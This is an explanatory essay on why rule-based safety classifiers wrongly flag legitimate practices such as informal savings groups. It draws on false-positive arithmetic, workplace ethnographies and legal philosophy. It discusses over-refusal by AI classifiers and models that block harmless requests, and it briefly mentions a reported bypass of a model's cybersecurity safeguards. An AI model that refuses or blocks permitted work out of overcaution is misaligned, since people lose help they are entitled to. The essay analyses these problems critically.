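# Why rule-based safety classifiers misfire on locally legitimate practices

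## What are safety classifiers, and when is a flag a mistake?

A safety classifier is a model or a set of rules that labels text, or an action that a program is about to take, as allowed or not allowed under a written policy. Companies use classifiers in chatbots, payment systems and online marketplaces, and more recently around AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as editing files or sending money with little supervision. When a company attaches a consequence to the label, such as refusing a flagged message or holding a flagged payment for human review, the classifier and the consequence together form a guardrail.

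Policy writers have particular dangers in mind, such as fraud, money laundering, weapons and stolen data. The people whose messages and payments go through the classifier follow many practices the writers never considered, and some of these look on paper like what the policy forbids. A practice is locally legitimate if the people it affects accept it and can justify it, whether or not anyone has written it down or registered it. Classifiers sometimes block such practices, for reasons that have as much to do with written rules in general as with AI.

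In a savings group of twelve neighbours, each member sends 20 dollars a week to a treasurer, who passes the whole 240 dollars to one member. They take turns receiving it, so after twelve weeks each member has paid in 240 dollars and received 240 dollars once. The first to receive it gets an interest-free loan from the other eleven, while the last builds up savings that are hard to spend early. Economists call this a rotating savings and credit association. The group has no contract or licence. Members keep paying after their turn because they know one another and would be ashamed to stop. The records available to a payment monitor don't show these relationships. They show a personal account that receives twelve small, equal sums a week and immediately sends the total to somebody else, a pattern that also fits some ways of moving criminal money.

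### What a classifier reads and what a flag sets off

A classifier can examine the user's request before the main model answers, the answer as the model produces it, or an action that an agent proposes. For example, Anthropic launched the language model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a set of classifiers, which it described as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and prevent the main model from responding. If they flagged a request as concerning cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using one model's output to train a competing one), a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user was notified. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. Anthropic acknowledged in the launch announcement that the safeguards would "sometimes catch harmless requests".

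According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, safety classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, including stored memory, files and web search results, so a user can be blocked over words they never typed. If the user has turned off automatic model switching, the conversation pauses until they edit the message or send it to a weaker model. A developer using the API gets a reason for the block instead of an answer, unless they have set up a fallback. In some categories, Anthropic also charges for requests it blocks before the model produces any output, to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

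Classifiers for agents review actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that checks each step before a coding agent takes it and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking a person to approve steps.

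Other flags have no visible effect. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after it responds, and the assessment includes a priority score for human review. The same label can therefore have no effect on a harmless person, get them a weaker answer, or cause them considerable trouble, for example if the guardrail holds a savings group's payout in the week that a member's rent is due.

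### Where the rules sit

The oldest way to build a classifier is to write the rules by hand. Someone states a condition and the software applies it. A hypothetical rule might hold any personal account that receives more than ten deposits a week from different senders, and it would hold the treasurer's account in the group's first week. Hand-written rules are still used. In Claude Code, the user's own permission rules mostly run before the classifier, and organisations can add "hard deny" rules for actions they never want the agent to take.

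A trained classifier, by contrast, learns from examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a policy, and the model learns to reproduce the labels. The model is not given the policy itself, so it relies on whatever features happen to separate the safe examples from the unsafe ones. If none of the examples includes a savings group, the model still classifies one by those features.

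The model OpenAI was announcing is a newer type that takes the policy and the content together at run time and returns a verdict with its reasoning, so a developer can change the policy by editing its text. It is slower, and OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled samples can still do better. Companies therefore combine methods. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the relevant content, which a reasoning model then reviews.

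A neural-network classifier is rule-based if the labels in its training data follow written rules, even though nobody can point to a line in the network that contains them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how changing such rules changed a classifier's behaviour. Staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", a collection of rules about what to block and what to allow, then developed new training data from it and retrained the classifier. In the company's testing, biology-related fallbacks dropped by about 85 percent.

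All three designs are rule-based in the sense that people decide beforehand, in general terms, which kinds of case to stop, and the system sorts each new case by those terms. Whether the rules are in code, labels or the model's instructions greatly affects how much work a correction takes. It matters less to the treasurer, because all three systems lack her neighbours' knowledge of who is paying whom, and why, unless somebody supplies it.

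### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

Trained classifiers often produce a score and flag any case that scores above a threshold chosen by the developer. A false negative is a harmful case that the classifier lets through, and a false positive is a flag on something that the policy's purpose gives no reason to stop. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Researchers use the term "over-refusal" when a language model itself declines a harmless request, with or without a separate classifier.

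The best threshold for flagging a case depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose the score is an accurate probability *p* that the case is harmful, missing a harmful case does damage *M*, and flagging a harmless one does damage *F*. Flagging is worth it when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false flag, the threshold is 1 percent, and among cases near the threshold, the developer should accept flagging up to 99 harmless ones to stop one harmful one.

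Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses similar reasoning, without the algebra. It explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are likely benign. The company calls this band of requests a "safety margin", and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. For biology, the company argued that misuse could be catastrophic, which makes *M* enormous. That seems defensible for virology, but the argument applies poorly to a payout of 240 dollars, where *M* is modest and a household bears *F*. The formula also has a weakness as companies are likely to use it, because the company that estimates *F* is not the one that bears it.

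Besides moving the threshold, a developer can retrain the classifier or rewrite its rules. In June 2026 Anthropic trained a new classifier to block a reported way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. It blocked that technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flagged more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic says that after it rewrote the biology rules in August, many more everyday health questions got through, and that it checked that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research content (dual-use means useful for good or ill). Better rules can reduce one type of error without an equal rise in the other, which moving a threshold cannot do.

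Anthropic's own documents define a mistaken flag in more than one way. In a safety document on Fable 5.1, the next version of the model, Anthropic defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block" and separately discusses benign uses blocked out of caution. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the launch page for the same model, counts any flag on benign content as a mistake.

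Whether it is a mistake to flag a savings group's treasurer depends on whether we judge the flag by the policy's intended scope or by its purpose. A policy might ban collecting money from several people and paying it out without a licence, in order to protect the public from fraud. A classifier that flags the treasurer does what its makers intended, but the flag is a mistake when judged by the policy's purpose, because nobody is defrauding anybody. Purpose is the better standard for deciding whether people have been wronged, but it is much harder to measure. If the people who label the test cases follow the policy's wording, they will mark the treasurer's activity as a violation, so the flag will count as correct and the published false-positive rate will leave it out.

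### Unregistered, unlawful, harmful

The savings group belongs to the informal economy, meaning work and trade outside the registration, tax or regulation that the law provides for, though the goods and services may be lawful. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, defined the term in a 2015 recommendation, reproduced in the Australian Department of Employment's *Submission Report on ILO Instrument*. The definition covers all economic activity that formal arrangements do not cover, or do not cover sufficiently, "in law or in practice", but excludes illicit activities such as trade in forbidden goods, trafficking in persons and money laundering. It therefore includes a fruit seller without a permit but not a drug dealer.

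Informal employment made up 57.9 percent of employment worldwide in 2025, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and economic growth*, a share that has barely changed since 2015. In sub-Saharan Africa and the least developed countries, it was nearly nine workers in ten. People Matters' *Nearly 58% of global workforce still trapped in informal employment* reports much the same share from an ILO analysis, but notes that many informal jobs are inside registered firms, and that in Timor-Leste and Cambodia more than half of public-sector jobs are informal. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many people trade without papers, let alone how many belong to savings groups. It does show that most of the world's workers ordinarily work outside formal arrangements, so a missing document is weak evidence of wrongdoing.

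"Unregistered", "unlawful" and "harmful" mean different things. "Unregistered" describes the state of the records. The ILO's phrase "in law or in practice" allows for both activities that no rule covers and activities where a rule exists but has no effect. A savings group might need a licence in one country and nothing in the next. "Unlawful" means that someone has broken a rule. The fruit seller may have broken one, even though the fruit she sells is sound. "Harmful", for the purpose of judging a flag, means that someone suffers the kind of loss the policy exists to prevent. A lender that hides its charges is harmful even if it is registered and licensed. A treasurer who disappears with the ninth week's money is also harmful, and informality makes her harder to pursue.

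The ILO text acknowledges that most people enter the informal economy because they lack other opportunities, but it also asks governments to prevent and sanction deliberate avoidance of taxes and labour law. Registration, often a single field in a form, is the easiest of the three for a classifier to check, but the policy is about harm, which is the hardest to check.

### Two sums

In a hypothetical example, a classifier checks one million cases, of which 1,000 (0.1 percent) are harmful. It detects 90 percent of the harmful cases, so it flags 900 correctly and misses 100. Its false-positive rate is 2 percent, so it also flags 19,980 of the 999,000 harmless cases. About 4 percent of its 20,880 flags are correct.

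Even a good classifier can be wrong in most of its flags when harm is rare, because a small error rate across the many harmless cases can produce more flags than a high detection rate across the few harmful ones. Statisticians call this the base-rate effect. For even half of the flags to be right, with detection still at 90 percent, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09 percent.

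A real system can have a false-positive rate below 2 percent and still face the same problem. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment on Fable 5 flags 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. At those rates, the same imaginary million would produce 780 true flags and 9,990 false ones, or about thirteen false flags for each true one. This is a rough estimate, because the reported rates treat another classifier's verdict as the standard and the 0.1 percent share of harmful cases is invented. Thirteen to one may be workable for a tool that ranks conversations for human reviewers, but it would be a much more serious problem for a guardrail that froze an account at every flag.

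People whose transactions are checked more often can expect more false flags. In a savings group where twelve members each pay in every week and one of them receives the pot, there are thirteen transfers a week, or 156 by the time everyone has had a turn. If a monitor checks each transfer and wrongly flags 2 percent of them, the group should expect about three false flags over that period.

A second hypothetical example drops the assumption that all harmless users face the same risk of being flagged. Suppose 10 percent of them are informal traders, whom the classifier flags at a rate of 8 percent, and it flags the other 90 percent at a rate of 1 percent. The overall false-positive rate is 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.7 percent. That is lower than the 2 percent in the first example, so a developer who looked only at the average would be pleased. But the traders account for 0.8 of those 1.7 points,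 which means a tenth of the harmless users receive 47 percent of the false flags. If the developer then halves the rate for everyone except the traders, the average drops to 1.25 percent, but the traders' share of the false flags rises to 64 percent.

Something like this happened with Fable 5. Fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, but Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, so the average was of no use to a biologist. The company knew where the burden fell because it had chosen biology as a category, whereas nobody had chosen savings groups. To work out the traders' 8 percent, a developer would first have to identify which users are informal traders, who are seldom listed in any register.

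## What did studies of workplaces find about written procedures?

Work in offices and factories rarely matches the written procedures, and managers have always found it hard to explain why. From the 1960s onwards, a few sociologists and anthropologists sat with receptionists, clerks, repair technicians and print workers, sometimes tape-recording them, and noted what they did when a written rule was hard to apply to a case. Many of these researchers practised ethnomethodology, the study of the everyday methods people use to make sense of what they and others are doing.

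The people in these studies could ask someone a question while working through a form, which the payment monitor checking the savings group cannot do. The studies therefore show what people add to a written rule to make it work, and so what a machine lacks when it has only the rule.

### A receptionist and a queue

In *Record-Keeping and the Intake Process in a Public Welfare Agency* (1969), the sociologist Don Zimmerman described one district office he had observed, which he called the Lakeside Office. He wrote that because the staff were giving out public money, their basic problem was to establish that each applicant was in need and to build a case that justified granting all, part or none of the aid requested.

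In a second essay, published in 1970, he examined how receptionists assigned applicants to caseworkers for a first interview. The rule was to take applicants in order and put each one in the next available cell of a chart of caseworkers. This divided the work without anyone having to make a decision. When one interview ran long, the next applicant on that caseworker's list was stuck, while people further down the chart could go in to see other caseworkers. The rule had helped cause the delay, and following it literally would have kept the applicant waiting, so the receptionist suspended it and changed the assignment.

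People at the desk saw this as a reasonable solution to a minor dilemma, and hardly as a violation. The chart existed to get applicants seen in an orderly way, and following it this time would have worked against that. Using the rule properly included knowing when to suspend it. An auditor who had only the rule and the chart would have recorded an error, much as a labeller who follows a policy's wording marks the savings group's treasurer as violating it.

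The same discretion could hide favouritism. A receptionist who moved a friend up the queue would also call it reasonable. She had to give a reason that her colleagues would accept, but that is a weak check if everyone at the desk shares a prejudice.

### Records put in order afterwards

It may not be surprising that rules bend in welfare offices, where the work is full of judgement calls. Accounting is a harder test because, as Suchman (1983) pointed out, accountants have much more explicit standards for a proper record than a welfare office or a psychiatric clinic does. Lucy Suchman was an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and her paper, *Office Procedure as Practical Action*, reported on conversations she had recorded in a large corporation's accounting office in the summer of 1979.

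The procedure for paying a bill had seven steps. In outline, the purchasing department sends the accounting office a copy of each order, the receiving department sends a list of what has arrived, and the supplier sends an invoice. A clerk matches the three documents, checks prices, quantities and tax, and starts the payment. Everything then goes into a file behind a copy of the cheque.

Suchman followed a case that none of the seven steps covers. It began with a past-due invoice for items 6 and 7 of an eight-item order whose original purchase order was missing. According to the receiving document, all eight items had arrived, but the file of paid bills held invoices only for items 3 and 8. Apparently nobody had paid for items 1, 2, 4 and 5, yet the supplier insisted that payment for 6 and 7 would complete the transaction.

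The supervisor searched the folder of past payments while the clerk reread the papers they already had. The clerk noticed that the invoice for item 8 was a second page. Its 117 dollars of tax did not fit the price of item 8 alone, so the missing first page must have listed items 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the office had already paid for them. The supervisor told the clerk to call the supplier, promise payment for items 6 and 7, and ask for the first page in return.

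The office acted as though the record were complete, then filled in what was missing. Suchman denies that this was faking. The staff had worked out what the company owed, and they treated the procedure as a description of what a finished file should contain, which left them to decide how to produce it. An auditor who later opened the folder would find an orderly transaction and little trace of how the staff had pieced it together.

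The business records that survive are the ones people have already tidied, so a classifier trained on them may learn how transactions look after somebody has repaired them. It may then rate an honest transaction with a page still missing as more unusual than a clerk would. Suchman did not make or test this argument, but it follows fairly directly from what she saw.

### Four copies of page one

Suchman's best-known study was of a photocopier. She describes how the study began in *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, the 2007 edition of her 1987 book *Plans and Situated Actions*. Customers were complaining that a new, feature-rich Xerox copier was "too complicated", so the company's customer service managers visited its research centre. Xerox's advertisement for the copier showed a figure in a white lab coat and promised that users need only press the green button. Suchman persuaded her colleagues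 to install the copier and filmed some of them trying to use it. These scientists and engineers also had trouble, so a lack of technical sophistication could not explain the difficulty.

Other colleagues were meanwhile building an "expert help system" for the copier. They based its design on AI research of the time, which treated purposeful action as carrying out a plan. The user answered questions about the job, and the system used the answers to select a plan and display its instructions one step at a time. Sensors registered a few events, such as a closed cover, a page in a tray or a press of a button. After each event, the program worked backwards from the last step of the plan until it found a condition the user had not yet met, then displayed the instruction for that step.

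This arrangement was clever and often worked. When one pair of users decided to redo a copy at a reduced size, the program skipped the instructions for placing the book on the glass because the cover was already closed. It did this without any record of the first attempt.

Suchman filmed first-time users, many of them in pairs so that they would talk about what they were doing. She transcribed the films in columns that separated what the users did and said from the small part that the sensors could detect. One pair wanted four copies of a document with several loose pages.

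The first instruction on the screen was to load all the pages into the document handler. They loaded one page, probably because older copiers took pages one at a time, and nothing in the film suggests that they read the instruction. The sensor detected paper in the handler, which was all the step required, so the screen showed the next instruction, which was to press Start. They pressed it, and the machine made four copies of page one.

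One of the women then asked whether the machine had made four copies of the first page, and looked at the screen for an answer. The screen showed that the copies were ready, which was true and gave her no reason to suspect a problem. The next instruction was to remove the originals. She took out page one, and the screen then showed an instruction to remove the copies. Instead, she put page two into the handler. The sensor registered paper there again, so the screen went back to the instruction to remove the original. She took this as confirmation, since she had just removed one original and put in the next. From then on she was waiting for the machine to copy page two, but the program could not proceed until she took page two out.

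A colleague standing beside her would have understood the trouble from her question, but the program had no access to the question and registered a single page in the handler the same way as a complete document. Suchman called this kind of trouble a garden path, in which the user's mistake happens to satisfy the program's conditions and the next instruction hides it. Suchman also found false alarms, as when another pair, who had asked for five copies of a bound document, stopped in confusion because only one came out. The machine was correctly making a loose master copy from which it would later print the five.

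An engineer could add a test for the number of pages. Suchman considered this and thought her point still held, because the test would substitute for something an observer learns by listening to the users, and other versions of the problem would be harder to test for. The payment monitor has a similar problem with the treasurer, because the facts that distinguish her from a money launderer are outside the account. Users can tell a current language model what is going on, which is a great advantage over the copier, but the model still has to assess whether their explanation is credible.

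### What the repair manual left out

The anthropologist Julian Orr accompanied Xerox technicians on calls to repair copiers. His book *Talking about Machines* (1996) describes their service calls, their dealings with customers and their many conversations over lunch. Xerox's documentation led them from an error code through a series of tests to a repair, with instructions at each test for what to do next. This worked for faults the designers had foreseen, but did not always cover the problems that arose as machines aged, customers mistreated them in different ways, and faults combined.

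In one case Orr observed, a copier kept failing and its error codes did not match its behavior. The technician called in a specialist, who could not make sense of it either. The only documented step left was to replace the whole machine, which would have embarrassed them in front of the customer. So they kept running it and told each other stories about other machines with similar symptoms, checking each story against what the copier did next, until they could explain all the evidence. The diagnosis then became a new story for other technicians to use.

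These stories were useful because they included circumstances that a table linking codes to parts leaves out, such as the sort of office, what the previous technician had replaced, and which code turned out to be misleading. A technician who heard one could judge whether the machine in front of her was a similar case.

In *Organizational Learning and Communities-of-Practice* (1991), John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid used Orr's research on repair technicians to argue that companies misunderstand their own work. They contrasted canonical practice, the job as manuals and training courses describe it, with what people do to get the job done. The managers who commissioned the repair documentation wanted less-trained staff to be able to follow it, so it gave directions with little explanation. When the directions failed, a technician who had only the manual had nothing to reason from. Brown and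 Duguid concluded that more prescriptive instructions made the job harder, because technicians then had to improvise an understanding of the machine as well as a repair. Managers who saw only the canonical version could also unintentionally harm the actual work, for example by cutting the "unproductive" time technicians spent talking.

### Software that disrupted the work it recorded

The receptionist, the accounting clerk and the technicians all had room to depart from the written procedure. In *Workflow From Within and Without*, Bowers, Button and Sharrock (1995) studied people who had much less room, because they had to account for their work in terms set by software. These people worked for a British printing company with more than 2,000 staff, which had taken over a government department's print shops. Its contract required it to monitor shop-floor jobs with a computer system, which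 the researchers called PF2, and to justify its work and charges to the department at monthly meetings.

The researchers first described how the printers kept work flowing without PF2. Orders arrived unpredictably, and the printers seldom printed them strictly in date order. An operator would look through the in-tray for a long, simple job, start it, and scan the next few jobs into the machine's memory while it ran. Staff started regular monthly reports before the order had come in, which they called "jumping the gun". They could hear from a change in a machine's sound that its paper was running out, and they refilled it for whoever was away. At one site, when the shop floor was overloaded, staff could pass a job to Mary, who worked at the customer counter, with a glance and a nod through the window between them.

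PF2 could not represent most of this. Operators recorded each process on keypads around the shop floor, and the program assumed that a job was a series of processes, each with one operator, and that an operator did one process at a time. It also required a job number before anyone could record work, so work done before a job had a number did not appear in the record. An operator who was scanning one job while another printed could log only one of them. If three people worked together on a large job, they had to choose one to credit with it, and the other two would appear idle. If one operator took over another's machine at lunchtime, she had to log the work in his name, so the record did not show his lunch break.

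Logging jobs on the keypads also took time. A job of twenty thousand copies took about as long to log as a job of two, and an unusual job could take several minutes. For example, an operator who logged thirty jobs a day at three minutes each would spend an hour and a half a day on logging.

The company could not abandon PF2 without breaching its contract, so the staff found workarounds, or departures from a written procedure to get the work done. The London site used a feature that let operators log several small jobs as a group. The program divided the materials equally among the jobs, so a customer who had ordered only white paper might appear to have used 0.09 sheets of blue. Even with this workaround, the London staff worked overtime every week. In six months they cleared their in-trays during the working day only once, after PF2 had been down for three days. The northern sites gave up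 on live recording. They worked as they always had, made notes on paper, and had one administrator type the day's work into PF2 afterwards in a form the program would accept.

PF2 only recorded work and never stopped a printing press, but it changed how people worked because they had to answer for what it recorded. A classifier that only logs its flags could have a similar effect, even if a company describes it as harmless. The northern sites' solution produced the most orderly records, but these had the loosest connection with how and when the work had happened, which should worry anyone who relies on such logs as evidence. A later study of colour printing, *Colour, it's just a constant problem*, describes much the same responses to workflow systems in general. People rearrange their work to fit the system, sometimes after the fact, or they work around it or ignore it.

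The government department had good reason to ask for records of what it was paying for, because it was spending public money, and Bowers and colleagues did not conclude that it was wrong to want them. They accepted that a system like PF2 could be a reasonable solution, provided that the company budgeted for the extra work, the customer did not ask for records that would backfire on it, and everyone understood how the printers organised their work.

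### Working to rule

Trade unions have long exploited this dependence on unofficial practice through the work-to-rule, in which employees do exactly what the regulations require and nothing more. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott describes Paris taxi drivers who protested against the authorities by obeying every article of the traffic code, which brought traffic to a standstill. He also describes workers at the American manufacturer Caterpillar who went back to the engineers' official procedures during a dispute, knowing that these were slower and gave worse results than the methods they had worked out themselves.

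In a work-to-rule, employees follow written procedures to the letter, and output falls. If the procedures fully described how the work gets done, following them would change nothing, so employees must normally be doing something else. This evidence is imperfect because people in a dispute want the work to slow down. If a rule tells a driver to make "adequate" checks, a protesting driver can choose the most laborious reading of "adequate". Some of the delay therefore comes from hostile interpretation and some from inefficient rules, and researchers can't tell from the total how much comes from each. Even the hostile interpretation gives the researchers' case some support, because it shows that the wording permitted an absurd reading and that employees normally chose a sensible one. But a slowdown does not prove that the usual shortcuts are safe, since some of the checks people normally skip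 may be there for a good reason.

Scott calls what the rules leave out "metis", a Greek word for cunning or practical intelligence. He means the know-how that people acquire by doing something repeatedly in a particular place, like a harbour pilot's knowledge of one port's currents and sandbanks. A ship's captain understands navigation in general, but hands over to the pilot to enter the harbour.

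Metis is hard to write down, but some of it can be put into words. One of Scott's examples is a short rule, traditionally credited to the Native American Squanto, to plant corn when the oak leaves are the size of a squirrel's ear. The rule works in a late spring or a cold valley, where a date from an almanac would fail, because the farmer has to look at an oak. A written rule can evidently convey local knowledge if it tells people what to go and find out. Scott also acknowledged that people may guard their metis for their own advantage, and that some traditional remedies don't work.

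### Plans as resources

These studies all describe plans as what Suchman called resources for action. A person uses a plan or rule, along with whatever else she can see, remember or ask about, to decide what to do and later to explain what she did. Suchman compared plans to maps. A mapmaker can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller will see it for herself, and nobody can tell from the map alone how she will match it to the terrain.

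Applying a rule therefore takes at least one judgement that the rule does not supply, which is whether the case is the kind the rule is for. Philosophers have reached a similar conclusion by argument alone. The Lakeside receptionist made that judgement when she decided that the chart was not meant for a stalled queue. Competent rule-following includes recognising when a rule does not apply, so an observer who counts every departure from the wording as a mistake will misjudge some of the most competent decisions. Not every departure is right, though, and rules are still useful. The accounting clerk, for example, needed the procedure to know that anything was missing.

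Suchman also made the stronger claim in 1983 that full automation of such work was neither possible nor desirable. The claim that it was impossible no longer holds, because an AI agent can now search a folder, notice that an invoice begins at page two and write to the supplier. Her observation about procedures still holds, because an agent that did this would be carrying out the kind of inquiry she described rather than executing the seven steps.

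### How far the evidence reaches

These findings rest on a few small studies. Suchman's accounting paper analyses one episode, and she called it "suggestive rather than exhaustive". The copier study involved a handful of first-time users in a research laboratory, and she later described it as a kind of uncontrolled laboratory inquiry that reveals little about how people operate copiers during ordinary work. In *Work, Ethnography and System Design*, Anderson (1997) wrote that Suchman's book on the copier study seemed to demonstrate, more than any other study, the potential of fieldwork-based social science for designing interactive computer systems, but he noted that it is not strictly an ethnography in the classical sense. Researchers who look for trouble with procedures will also tend to find and publish it. *Workflow Systems* (2000) is a useful corrective because it reports three cases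 in which a workflow-like system did support its users.

A single well-recorded episode, especially one from an accounting office, counts heavily against the long-held general claim that office work consists of carrying out prescribed steps. But such episodes can't be used to estimate how often procedures fail, however many are collected. For the savings group, the studies explain how a sensible rule can misfire on a legitimate practice, but they don't show whether it does so in one case in ten or one in ten thousand.

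Larger studies of rules tend to address a different question. *Formalization and Consistency Heighten Organizational Rule Following* (Borry, 2018) used surveys and experiments to test which features of a rule make people more likely to obey it, and found that writing the rule down and applying it consistently helps. The paper assumes that following rules makes organisations more effective by bringing individual behaviour into line with what the organisation prefers. The workplace studies question that assumption, but both kinds of research could be right, since people may obey written rules more readily and some of that obedience may do harm.

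Some work does go better with a fixed procedure. Haynes and colleagues introduced a 19-item checklist in eight hospitals around the world, and deaths after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, 2009). A surgical team shouldn't have to rely on metis to remember which leg to operate on. Yet when 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted surgical checklists, Urbach and colleagues found no significant drop in deaths, which went from 0.71 to 0.65 percent (*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, 2014). The Ontario hospitals had less room for improvement, so the two results are not directly comparable. A common explanation is that some teams used the list to stop and talk while others only ticked the boxes, in which case the benefit depended on how teams used it. A checklist also covers only the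 few points that are the same in every operation and leaves the rest to the surgeon. Procedures seem to be safest where cases are alike in the ways that matter and someone present can stop when they are not.

In a 1993 issue of *Cognitive Science* devoted to the dispute, Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, argued that Suchman and her allies had attacked a view no serious researcher held, that a plan is a fixed sequence of movements. They saw a plan as a strategy for choosing each action based on current information, and argued that a program can represent both the strategy and the information in symbols. By this account, a driver who brakes for a pedestrian is still following her plan to drive home.

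Suchman replied that she had never denied that people plan. One of her examples was a canoeist who studies the rapids from above and decides on a route. Planning puts the canoeist in the best position to use her skill, but once she is in the water she has to respond to the current. In the 2007 edition, Suchman left the original argument unchanged, added notes on wording that had caused misunderstanding, and maintained that the argument held as well as it had twenty years earlier.

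Both sides have a point, and they were partly talking about different things. Vera and Simon were right that a plan can contain conditions and feedback, and the copier's help system contained both. But it could respond only to events that its designers had thought to detect. Some AI researchers had seen this difficulty early. Richard Fikes, who had helped create one of the first AI planning programs, and Austin Henderson worked at the same Xerox centre as Suchman. Fikes and Henderson (1980) argued that a person carrying out an office procedure does something different in kind from a computer executing one, because the person often has to plan and solve problems in the particular situation, drawing on open-ended knowledge about the world. They concluded that programs should support people in that problem solving. A guardrail that holds a payment based on the account history alone leaves out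 that problem solving.

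## How does a written policy turn an ordinary practice into a violation?

A payment company can't judge every account in advance, so it describes a kind of account and decides how to treat all accounts that fit. Philosophers of law have long argued about how such rules go wrong. A rule may cover cases that its purpose doesn't, or it may be unclear which cases its words cover. Some philosophers also doubt that any rule can settle how people should apply it. A classifier can run into all of these problems, and fixing one may not help with the others.

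### Guide dogs and careful fifteen-year-olds

In *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer described a rule as a generalisation that people follow even in cases it fits badly. Every such rule has a justification. For example, a state that wants responsible drivers can't examine every teenager's character, so it sets a minimum driving age of sixteen. This keeps some careful fifteen-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless adults onto it. A rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases its justification gives no reason to cover, and under-inclusive when it misses cases it should cover. A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" sign is over-inclusive because it keeps out a well-behaved guide dog, and under-inclusive because it doesn't keep out bears.

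Better drafting can reduce over-inclusiveness, but Schauer thought that any rule will be over-inclusive to some degree. If a waiter admits every dog that won't bother the diners, he is applying the justification for the "no dogs" sign directly and treating the sign as only a rule of thumb. The sign works as a rule only if it gives him a reason to turn away even a dog that would be no trouble.

A policy is over-inclusive when its wording covers cases other than the harmful ones it is meant to stop. Suppose the wording covers 1,000 accounts, of which 400 belong to fraudsters and 600 to savings groups. A classifier that applied the wording perfectly would flag all 1,000, and 600 of those flags would be false positives.

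### Vehicles in the park

In a 1958 passage reprinted on Harvard's *legal theory* page, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but Hart was less sure about bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He argued that general words must have a "core of settled meaning", because otherwise people couldn't use them to communicate. A penumbra of debatable cases surrounds this core, where knowing the language doesn't settle the answer and somebody has to choose. Hart later called this feature of legal language "open texture".

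Lon Fuller replied to Hart in the same law review. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) reports that Fuller insisted a rule's language could never determine a legal outcome by itself. His counterexample was a truck that veterans want to display in the park as a memorial. The truck seems to be a vehicle, but keeping it out would do nothing for peace or safety.

In *Formalism* (1988), Schauer admitted that Fuller's truck is a slightly awkward example, because something that can't move may not count as a vehicle. He suggested another example, in which a bus bans live animals and a passenger carries three goldfish in a sealed plastic bag. The goldfish are clearly live animals, but the rule's purpose presumably doesn't cover them, so the rule is over-inclusive rather than vague. Schauer thought Fuller had gone too far, because words carry a meaning that readers can grasp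 without knowing the rule's purpose.

The savings group could face either problem, depending on how the company words its policy. If the policy forbids "unregistered investment schemes", the group is in the penumbra, because it is debatable whether neighbours who take turns with a pot of money are investing. A clearer definition could exclude them. If the policy forbids collecting money from several people and paying it out without a licence, the group is in the core, and clearer wording would only make the classifier wrongly flag it more consistently.

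### A pupil who adds 2

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a more radical doubt in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He describes a pupil who has learned to add 2 but, after reaching 1000, writes 1004, then 1008. The pupil believes he is carrying on as before. His teacher could give him a second rule for interpreting the first, but the pupil could misread that too. Section 201 presents the apparent result as a paradox, that "no course of action could be determined by a rule", because any action agrees with the rule on some interpretation.

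Later in the same section, Wittgenstein calls this reasoning a misunderstanding, although writers often quote that sentence as his own conclusion. He wrote that there is a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that people show it in what they call following the rule or going against it. Elek Lane argues that Wittgenstein wanted to show that the paradoxical conclusion is unacceptable. Scholars still disagree about the passage. The essay *The Paradox in PU § 201* describes furious reactions to the philosopher Saul Kripke's interpretation. Critics accused Kripke of ignoring the second part of the section, and the essay replies that some of them ignored the third.

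People apply a rule in the same way because they have learned a shared practice, and more written instructions can't entirely replace that practice. Schauer read Wittgenstein as saying that a word's meaning depends on how a community uses it, not on how one speaker uses it on one occasion. A team of labellers can therefore agree among themselves about what counts as "collecting money for others", and so can the members of a savings group, but the two groups may still disagree.

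### Why anyone would want a rigid rule

Schauer defended rules on the grounds that most decision-makers don't weigh every relevant fact correctly. He granted nearly everything critics say about rules, including that someone who follows a rule can never do better than someone who does weigh every relevant fact correctly, and will sometimes do worse.

*Formalism* begins with predictability. People can plan around a rule if they and the officials who apply it agree on what it covers, and if the officials treat everything it covers alike. If a park bans vehicles but its keeper may consider whether a particular vehicle offends the ban's purpose, drivers can no longer be sure whether they will be let in.

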